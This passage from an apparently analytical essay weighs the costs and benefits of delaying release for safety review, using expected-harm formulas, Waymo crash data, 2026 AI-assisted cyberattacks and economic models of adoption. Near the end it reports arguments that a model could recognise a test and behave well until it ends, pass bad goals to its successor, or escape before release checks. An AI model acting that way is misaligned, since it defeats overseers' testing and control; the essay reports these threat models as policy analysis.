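In the example, raising s from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the harm the review causes, from 16 to 8. With L at 1,000, the review prevents 10, so it now lowers expected harm. Early users may also find faults that the testers missed. If this raised d from 0.5 to 0.8, the review would prevent 16 instead of 10.

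But the early users are exposed to the fault too. Suppose its harm is proportional to use, so that it causes 100 weeks of illness a week at full use and 60 at s = 0.6. With a 2 per cent chance that the fault exists, the expected harm over two weeks is 0.02 × 60 × 2 = 2.4 weeks of illness. If d does not improve, the review prevents only 7.6 expected weeks of illness after subtracting this harm, and it causes 8, so it narrowly fails to lower expected harm.

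This deduction is much smaller when the danger comes from misuse and the early users are trustworthy, so staged access suits a cyber review better than a medical one.

### When to end a review

So far t has been fixed, but a reviewer usually has to decide each week whether to go on. Let D(t) be the chance that t weeks of review find and fix a fault, if there is one. The net gain from the review is then

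p × L × D(t) − B × (1 − s) × t

One more week of review adds p × L × [D(t + 1) − D(t)] to the gain and B × (1 − s) to the loss. The reviewer should therefore stop when the expected gain from another week is less than the benefit people would lose by waiting.

In the example, suppose each week of review catches about 29 per cent of the remaining faults. Two weeks then catch half, as before.

| Week | Share of faults caught that week | Worth if L = 5,000 | Worth if L = 1,000 | Cost of the week |
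|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 29.3 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 2 | 20.7% | 20.7 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.6 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 10.4 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.3 | 1.5 | 8 |

If L is 5,000, the reviewer should stop after four weeks, when the net gain is 43, compared with 34 after two weeks. If L is 1,000, she should not start the review. Higher stakes justify a longer review, but the best length grows slowly because most of what a review can find turns up early. Raising L from 5,000 to 50,000 lengthens the best review only from four weeks to eleven.

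Staged access reduces the harm from waiting, so the best review is longer. At s = 0.6, a week of waiting adds only 4 to the expected harm, and with L at 5,000 the best review lasts six weeks. Companies that offer generous early access in the hope of a quick general release may therefore face a longer review.

The June order's 30-day limit would happen to suit the case where L is 5,000. It would be far too long for the smaller loss, and it would end the longest review before it was half done. That early cutoff is another reason to let officials extend the limit.

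The reviewer also has to update p during the review. Four weeks without a finding reduce the chance of a fault from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and the table already allows for that. An unexpected fault should make her more suspicious of the rest of the system, so she may be right to extend a review just after finding one. If a test gives no result until it ends three weeks later, she has to weigh all three weeks together, or she would stop after the first.

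Time in a queue adds to the cost and finds nothing, so it fails the rule whatever L is.

### RAND's forecast for self-driving cars

Few AI systems let us replace these letters with real numbers. Automated driving comes closest, because both self-driving cars and the human drivers they replace can kill people. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, report 39,345 deaths on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day and 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven.

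In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND estimated how many people would die if regulators allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and how many would die if regulators waited until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

In outline, the model calculates deaths for each year as

M × [(1 − a) × h + a × v]

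where M is the number of miles driven, a is the share of those miles in automated cars, h is the death rate per mile with human drivers, and v is the rate in automated cars. The user supplies the path of each number over the decades, including how far the new cars make people travel more and whether older automated cars can be upgraded. The model makes no prediction about how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve, as Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. It only works out what follows from the user's assumptions.

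Most of the benefit lost to a delay is lost in later years. If automated cars drove 5 per cent of all miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would cut deaths by half a per cent, or about 200 a year at the 2024 level. If they drove 80 per cent of all miles and were 90 per cent safer, they would cut deaths by 72 per cent, or about 28,000 a year. If a delay pushes back the whole process, each year of delay loses a year of the larger reduction, not just the smaller one. The weekly benefit B in the simple formula is constant, so the formula can badly understate the benefit lost by holding back a system that people would adopt gradually.

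RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, Americans can buy cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than a human driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers trust them sooner, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

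According to passages of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the permissive policy saved more lives over the long term in every future tested, and over the short term in nearly all of them.

Kalra and Groves's 500 futures are not 500 independent pieces of evidence, because they all assume that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads, so that holding them back also slows their progress. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that waiting would cause few additional deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought such improvement implausible.

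Events since then have been closer to the possibility they dismissed. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo instead ran a small fleet of taxis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is far from widespread deployment, since Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If deaths fell as much as injury crashes, which nobody has yet shown, a rule that required cars to be 75 per cent safer would have delayed Waymo very little, though it might have delayed a less careful company for years.

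The forecast also treats the cars' safety as known. *The Enemy of Good* is about how high to set the safety standard, whereas the purpose of a review is to find out whether a car meets it. Kalra herself said that there was no accepted way to tell.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars would replace human drivers who kill 1,000 people a year. There is an 80 per cent chance that the fleet is 25 per cent safer than those drivers and a 20 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent more dangerous. On average it is 10 per cent safer and saves 100 lives a year, so it meets the permissive standard. But if a year of tests could show which is true, the regulator could allow the fleet only if it is safer, which would save an average of 200 lives a year from then on.

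Whether the tests are worth a year's wait depends on how quickly people would learn from ordinary use that a fleet is bad. If they would learn this within a year, immediate release saves 100 more lives than testing first. If it would take three years, immediate release saves 300 lives over that period and testing first saves 400. If it would take two years, the two policies save the same number of lives.

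Road tests may take too long to provide the answer. Earlier research mentioned by Canadian Underwriter found that driving enough test miles to prove a car safe before release would take decades or longer. In the formula, d for such a test is close to zero over any review that a regulator would accept. This is a good argument for other kinds of tests, such as simulations of known fatal crashes, and for limited release with careful records.

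Kalra did not want regulators to allow cars that were barely better than human drivers. She said a crash by a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than any delay. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. When the report appeared, her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work. The model is public, so anyone who suspects bias can change its assumptions.

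### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same places, counting every crash regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
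| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over those miles, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo had about three. Waymo also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. It also varied by type of crash, with 96 per cent fewer injuries from collisions with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer from rear-end crashes.

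Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, support these figures. A study of 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for damaged property and 92 per cent fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, so old cars account for little of the difference.

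Waymo's researchers did most of this analysis, though journals have reviewed the methods and anyone can download the data. The researchers' most debatable choice is to raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three-quarters instead of 82 per cent. They also adjust the human rate to match the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, which are often more dangerous. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

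Even 271.3 million miles are too few to say much about deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about one time in six by chance. For this reason, Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately. Deaths can be counted in principle, but so far the argument depends on serious injuries.

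The figures exclude freeways, and analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas gets much snow. The figures also combine every version of the software, so a dangerous new version could do a lot of damage before the average changed noticeably. The record of earlier versions can reassure a reviewer who has to approve the next update, but she still has to test it.

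None of this evidence covers other companies. The federal order on crash reports requires companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. When Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025, only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report, and its results agree with Waymo's on which types have become rarer. But the mix would be the same if a company's cars had every type of crash twice as often. Regulators could require companies to report mileage at almost no cost, and that information would be more useful than many longer reviews.

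### A fault that outlasted its repair

Some Waymo cars have also slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then driven past it. This fault doesn't appear in crash data unless a car hits a child.

Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles in November 2025 and issued a recall the next month. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

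If Waymo is right, the fault lasted about four months longer than the company first believed. Software is easier to change than an airbag, but a reviewer shouldn't set L low just because the developer can send out a repair overnight, since the repair may not work. She should count the weeks until somebody has confirmed that it does, and in this case a regulator was still checking a year later.

Waymo's record also gives a rough estimate of the harm from taking the cars off the road during the inquiry. Early in 2026 the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week and, by Waymo's estimate, preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. The inquiry covers nearly three-quarters of the company's own vehicles, so withdrawing them would mean roughly one more serious-injury crash every eleven days. To justify withdrawing them, the regulator would have to think the remaining fault was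 likely to injure children about as often.

Waymo could remove most of the danger and preserve nearly all of the benefit by keeping its cars off school-bus routes for an hour or two on school days. In the formula, s would be close to 1, and even a long inquiry would sacrifice little of the benefit. A long inquiry is harder to justify in the agency's other open case. In January it began investigating a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and keeping away from buses would not prevent that kind of crash.

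### Cities and states that hold the cars back

The Minneapolis city council voted in 2026 to require a person in every autonomous vehicle while it operates. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override the veto on 15 October, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). The ordinance's supporters said they would try again, MPR News reported in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

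A year without driverless taxis would mean more injuries in Minneapolis if Waymo drove as well there as elsewhere. At the average rates, a service of 10 million miles a year, slightly more than Waymo has driven in Atlanta altogether, would prevent about 31 injury crashes, including about two that cause serious injuries. At the rates for Phoenix, where human drivers crash less, it would prevent about 14, including about one that causes serious injuries. Preventing these injuries matters, but there are few enough of them that a modest chance of a serious fault could outweigh the benefit.

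Minneapolis has a better reason than most cities to doubt the figures, because its winters are long and snowy and Waymo's cars have almost no record of driving in snow. A city can usually wait and learn from other places at no risk to its own residents, much as European doctors learned from American stent trials, but driving in Phoenix will never show how the cars handle ice. Somebody has to run the cars through a northern winter, and a service with a human monitor in each car is a sensible way to do it. If the company were willing to pay for the monitors, residents would keep much of the safety benefit, and the monitors could prevent some of the harm from a fault.

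Such a rule works as a review only if it can end. The city would have to record how often the monitors step in and say in advance what record would allow the company to remove them. If no record would, the monitors are a permanent condition of service, and the council should defend them as one. Pofahl (2026), in *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*, reports that neighboring St. Paul chose to commission a study instead. The study is useful only if its findings could change what the St. Paul council does.

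The dispute in Minneapolis was about jobs as well as safety. Some council members wanted to protect the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Both concerns also came up in Massachusetts, where drivers' unions rallied against Waymo and several groups testified about economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

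The Massachusetts governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing in an economic development bill. It dropped the provision, as the drivers wanted, after a state official met leaders of groups including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Wilkins (2026) gives this account in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that it is hard for policymakers to choose a direction until they know the total effect on society.

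Lost wages are a cost of release that recurs every week, so they reduce B, and a legislature may decide that they outweigh some injuries. But they don't justify a longer safety review, because testing the cars won't show whether the drivers will keep their jobs. The value of information on that question is zero. Fagan's uncertainty is a reason to wait only if someone is studying the effects in the meantime and the state would act on the answer. Otherwise Massachusetts is choosing not to have the service, and some people will be injured whom a safer driver would have spared.

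## Harms that are spread thin or have no known upper limit

Regulators can trace a Waymo crash to one car on one street, but a reviewer of a general model such as GPT-5.6 may have no usable figure for L, the loss from a fault, or for p, the chance that the fault exists. This can happen for two unrelated reasons.

*Diffuse harm* is spread over many people in small or untraceable amounts, as when thousands of break-ins each become slightly easier. The total may be large, but nobody can divide it among the models that contributed. *Hard-to-bound harm* has no credible upper limit or probability, so a few extreme outcomes dominate any estimate of the total. Better records would make diffuse harm easier to estimate, but they would not show how bad an event could be if it has never happened.

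### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using software that lets an AI model run much of an attack by itself. Security testers first developed such software to probe their own side's defences. The agency said the attacks were cheap largely because of this software and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who resell access to a company's hosted model without permission).

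A longer review of one American model would not have affected access to the open models, which anyone could already download. It would have somewhat affected the resellers, who can't easily sell access to a model that its developer hasn't released. But their customers could have used the model's predecessor, which was probably good enough. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

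Uren (2026) had made a similar point in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He described a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man was careless enough to edit his CV on a hacked server he was using for the attacks. Better models had already overtaken both models, and Uren thought the man could now do as well with an open model on his own computer. Uren concluded that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems.

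That goes further than his evidence. Uren concedes that Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in January, was worse than the leading American models at finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that worried officials about GPT-5.6. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, also warns that the leading models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". More difficult attacks may depend on the newest model, even though routine break-ins seem not to.

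A reviewer should therefore count only the attacks that need the model under review. Suppose that after the model's release, AI-assisted attacks would do £10 million of damage a week, and that attackers could do 95 per cent of that damage with models they already have. A two-week hold would then prevent at most £1 million of the £20 million of damage expected in that time. It would prevent less if the attackers struck two weeks later instead and nobody had used the time to improve their defences.

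Treating untraceable harm as zero would also be a mistake. If each of twenty releases raised the damage from cyberattacks by 3 per cent, together they would raise it by about 80 per cent, though hardly anyone would notice the effect of any one release.

Companies have little reason to correct for this themselves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that adopt AI, points out that breaches rarely stay inside one firm, so a firm may use more AI than is best for society. A regulator who can limit the use of AI but can't make firms defend themselves has to limit it more tightly. The paper's preferred remedy is to make breaches less damaging. The autumn attacks support that advice, since the NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

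### Whom a delay holds back

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to estimate how much a hold denies to each group. While a developer withholds a model, attackers and defenders can both look for a substitute, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of r a year, the extra capability that an immediate release would give it, measured t years later, is

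q × e^(−r × t)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and the rest is the chance that it would still have no substitute.

In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After a year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still not have one. If the model is equally useful to both, the defenders lose more than the attackers when it is withheld. Amateurs have almost no means of finding a substitute, so a hold deprives them of nearly everything the model would have given them.

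Staged access is supposed to help by giving selected defenders a head start. It succeeds only if they get their protection working before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of m a year and the head start lasts T years, the chance of success is

m / (m + r) × [1 − e^(−(m + r) × T)]

where r is now the attackers' rate. Commey assumes that selected defenders need about five months on average. With these figures, a head start as long as the thirteen-day hold on GPT-5.6 would succeed 8 per cent of the time, and the June order's 30 days would succeed 18 per cent of the time. A head start of 1.72 years, the best length in Commey's example, would succeed 72 per cent of the time.

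These percentages are not forecasts, because Commey chose the inputs for illustration and was writing about models that anyone can download. They do suggest that a short head start does little for organisations that take months to repair their systems. The rural hospital would need both early access to the model that finds the flaws and staff to install the repairs.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is more favourable to staged access. It models release as a game between a defender and an attacker, and applies this to Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Giving the new model to defenders first was the best choice across the range of costs it examined. But the game assumes the attacker stays one generation behind during the head start, whereas Commey allows attackers to catch up at any time. Commey's assumption is more realistic for routine attacks, given the NCSC's evidence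 on open models and resellers.

Neither model can replace a reviewer's own estimates. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and permanently controlled access was best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent when the inputs varied over narrower ranges and rose to 32 per cent when they varied over wider ones. In practice, reviewers should find out who already has a substitute and how quickly defenders can act. Officials have published neither for any of the 2026 holds.

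### Benefits that nobody can trace either

The NCSC's chief executive said that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. By the autumn, the chief executive said, software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each repair closes a way in that some attacker might have used, but no one will ever know which repairs prevented a break-in.

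Nobody could put a figure on the benefit of the British government's own trial either. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that AI models searched for weaknesses in nine government organisations for a month, at a cost of £13,000 in usage fees. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses the models had found. The repairs may have prevented a disaster or closed gaps that no attacker would have found, but they were almost certainly worth £13,000.

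A reviewer who leaves out attacks that were already possible with older models should also leave out flaws that defenders could have found with them. Otherwise the calculation will favour release, just as blaming the newest model for every AI-assisted attack would favour delay.

It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model. In September David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, Britain's main cybersecurity agency, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June with no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. The earlier statements may have been only about attacks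 on newly found flaws. If they weren't, the NCSC took about two months to see the increase, and a reviewer working in October would have badly underestimated L.

### When one unlikely outcome dominates the sum

Harm with no known limit is a problem even when everyone knows which system would be responsible. Suppose the reviewer of the hypothetical medical tool considers two worse possibilities in addition to the ordinary fault.

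| Outcome | Probability | Loss (weeks of illness) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 2% | 5,000 | 100 |
| National failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| Worldwide catastrophe | 1 in a million | 10 billion | 10,000 |

The catastrophe, which is equivalent to somewhat more than a week of illness for everyone alive, makes up 98 per cent of the total expected harm. A review that caught half of all these dangers would prevent an expected 5,100 weeks of illness. Each week of delay causes patients 8 weeks of illness, so the review could last twelve years before it did more harm than good. If the chance of catastrophe is instead one in a billion, the review could last only thirteen weeks. The reviewer could not use any test or record to determine which of these probabilities is right.

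The expected loss may have no upper limit. Suppose a loss ten times as large is always one-fifth as likely. Then each tenfold increase in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the reviewer can make the total as large as she likes by choosing where to stop counting. Leaving out the extreme outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because that amounts to setting their probability at zero.

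However, an enormous L does not by itself justify a review. The review also has to find and fix the danger, and the chance of that, d, may be tiny for a catastrophe that nobody knows how to test for. A regulator who spent two weeks checking chest scans would learn almost nothing about the risk of a worldwide disaster. Someone who calls for a review because of an extreme risk ought to name a test that could reveal it.

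Extreme benefits can also dominate the sum. If releasing a system a week earlier has a one in a million chance of stopping a pandemic, B could be as large and as uncertain as L.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for deciding such cases without the missing numbers. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. By that standard, officials did not have to prove that GPT-5.6 was dangerous before they asked to test it. A stronger version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe, which would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market until OpenAI did so.

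The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions it calls for. Holding back a system that might help stop a pandemic also risks a catastrophe, and nobody can show that the delay is safe, so the principle forbids both releasing the system and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they apply the principle only to the risks they happen to notice.

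The philosopher Daniel Steel probably has the best reply. A usable version of the precautionary principle has to specify how severe a harm must be and how good the evidence for it must be, and then apply the same standards to the precaution, which here is delay. If release meets the standards for a threatened catastrophe and delay does not, the principle supports delay. If both meet them, it doesn't, and the reviewer has to compare the two dangers in some other way.

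The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle further. He argues that people should avoid the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, the risky choice could end in something unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the safe choice offers. Someone waiting for a slightly better chatbot meets the last condition, but the cancer patient doesn't, because she cares a great deal about an early diagnosis.

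These replies defend the principle by limiting it to fewer cases. It can support a short delay in releasing a general model when users have a good substitute and the feared damage has no clear limit. It offers little guidance on systems that could extend or end everyone's life, because both releasing and delaying them may carry extreme risks.

Supporters of delay often add that a developer can still release a system after holding it back, but can't undo a release. The second point applies mainly to systems whose weights have been published. Some losses from waiting are also irreversible. For example, a patient whose tumour grew during a two-week delay can't get that time back.

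### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied the same choice with models in which society is unsure about a technology but can learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be slow. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors that switched will then be unable to switch back. A planner acting for society should let a sector switch only if

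αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains now by switching to the new technology. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the chance that the new technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the new technology. The brackets contain the lasting loss of the old output and the lasting damage, δ, beyond what the new technology produces. ρ is the planner's discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

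Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous and assume that a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

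Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible damage from a technology is large, people should adopt it more slowly if it improves faster. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also makes a short delay matter less compared with the huge benefits that would come later. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead. The closest they come to harm that is hard to bound is the case where the damage is uncertain. In that case, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small.

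These decades refer to the spread of a technology through a whole economy, not the length of a review. They also depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. His paper, published in 2025 in the journal *Economic Policy*, has two periods. In the main version people discover harm only by using the system, and the more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out before the second. If b is the benefit in each period, h the harm if the system is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and v the weight on the second period, then adopting fully at once is worth

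b − μh + v × (1 − μ) × b

provided that people can stop using a system they find to be harmful. The last part is the value of carrying on if it proves safe. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript makes a sign error when it turns this into a limit on μ, so the limit it states is too generous.)

Suppose b is 1, h is 4, μ is 35 per cent and v is 0.9. The system is not worth using for one period alone, because its expected harm of 1.4 exceeds its benefit of 1. The table shows the value of full adoption and of waiting over both periods, if either use or waiting reveals the whole truth.

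| How people learn | Can they stop later? | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | 0.19 | 0 |
| By use | No | −0.76 | 0 |
| By waiting | Yes | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| By waiting | No | −0.76 | 0.59 |

Immediate adoption is better only if people learn from using the system and can stop using it. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less about caution than about where evidence comes from. In this example, if people can stop later, waiting is better as long as tests during the wait would expose a harmful system more than about 58 per cent of the time.

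When people can't stop using a system once they adopt it, partial release is often the best choice in Gans's model. In the same example with μ at 20 per cent, a planner who ignored learning would choose full adoption, while one who allowed for it would limit adoption to about 69 per cent. With μ at 26 per cent, the first planner would choose no adoption, and the second would choose about 47 per cent in order to learn.

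AI reviewers learn some things from tests before release and others from watching how people use a system afterwards. Testers can measure a model's hacking skills before release, but they can't observe what thousands of criminals and hospital staff will do with it. Gans thinks that tests before release work well for drugs and building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to a product. For example, a student might stop trying because AI can write her essays, or might learn more from it in the long run, and laboratory tests wouldn't show which.

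By this reasoning, early release is easiest to justify for a model like GPT-5.6, which OpenAI can restrict or switch off, and hardest to justify for open models. The White House's plan to exempt open models therefore seems backwards, unless those models are so far behind that releasing another adds little danger.

### Rules for the pace of release

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company expands a technology and can't shrink it again. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting the company to the speed at which she would expand the technology herself, and revising that limit as evidence arrives. The company can stay below the limit without penalty.

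The limit works because the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If the company goes more slowly than the rules allow, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution benefits everyone. The limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway.

A limit of this kind would resemble staged access in which the number of users rises as results come in, and it would be more flexible than a fixed 30 days. But Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how high the limit should be or who should set it. Writing in June, before the autumn's attacks, they also judged, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was premature, because people had since learned a lot from stronger systems without significant harm.

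Individual companies may have their own reasons to deploy AI in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a small trial or wait. When AI improves quickly and a full deployment is hard to undo, the firm may do best to start a trial soon and commit later. A hospital could reason this way about the scan-reading tool even without a regulator. But the model includes only the firm's interests, not those of patients at other hospitals.

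*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when developers should pause for safety research. Knowledge gained early protects people for longer, but it may lose value as models change. If half of it stays useful after each step up in capability, only an eighth stays useful after three. A long study of today's model may therefore be a poor guide to next year's. If knowledge keeps its value and research is equally productive throughout, learning first is best.

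### The gap between internal and public systems

A company may already be using a model internally while the public waits for it. Anthropic had been using the first version of Mythos internally since 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written about four months later on the blog AI Futures Notes. The post argues that withholding a model from the public can make the world less safe if the company keeps using it and developing its successors.

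The argument concerns AI systems that might one day seize power or help a small group do so. A company first uses a new model internally, partly to build the next one. The dangerous step is letting the internal model do most of the research, because if it has bad goals, it can pass them on to its successor. A check just before the successor's public release would then come too late, because a system able to take over could probably pass the tests, win support for its release or escape.

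Meanwhile, the delay widens the gap between the systems insiders and outsiders can use. The public and most officials don't see how capable the newest systems are, so they are slower to respond. Power becomes more concentrated in the company, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker models. Giving a few partners access probably wouldn't solve most of these problems, according to the post. It concludes that developers and governments shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

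The author takes several objections to public release seriously. A release helps people who want to build weapons or break into computers, and the author accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short run. The longer-term effect is less clear, since releases also help society learn about the risks and give more defenders the tools. Biological weapons may be a worse case than cyberattacks because they are harder to defend against, although developers may find it easier to block dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders. Public release also lets rivals use the model in their own AI research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest drawback. Delaying releases might also be a first step towards slowing development itself. The author still leans towards release but is "far from confident".

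This argument proposes a mechanism but has no measurements to support it, and it applies much better to some delays than to others. The thirteen-day delay of GPT-5.6 added little to the gap. Mythos had been in use inside Anthropic for months, which is long enough for a company to make real progress on a successor. The post acknowledges that the shutdown of Fable 5 may have interrupted internal use too. If so, it widened the gap less than an ordinary hold would.

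*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also argues that checks before release come late. Some dangers appear only in use, and users found ways past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. Later training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. An advanced model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and thieves might steal a model that the developer never meant to release. CFG still calls testing before release "necessary", and wants governments to add rules that apply before developers build the most dangerous systems.

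CFG's position is easier to defend. Tests before release can miss some dangers, which is a reason to add earlier tests, but they can still help against a criminal who would misuse the model soon after release. The post's argument counts against long holds that leave the company free to carry on as before. A reviewer could address much of that argument by testing a model before the company uses it for research and by letting outside researchers study it during any hold. Under the June order, a company may already have been using a model for weeks when officials finish testing it.

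## Delay when the system could extend or end everyone's life

Thirteen days without GPT-5.6 made little difference to most people. A delay to superintelligence could matter far more, because a system much more capable than any human scientist might cure ageing and most diseases. About 170,000 people die every day, so if a review delayed those cures by thirteen days, about 2.2 million people would die in the meantime, and the cures might have saved most of them. But superintelligence might also kill everyone.

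The philosopher Nick Bostrom has supplied arguments to both sides, in papers 23 years apart.

### The cost of delay and the greater cost of extinction

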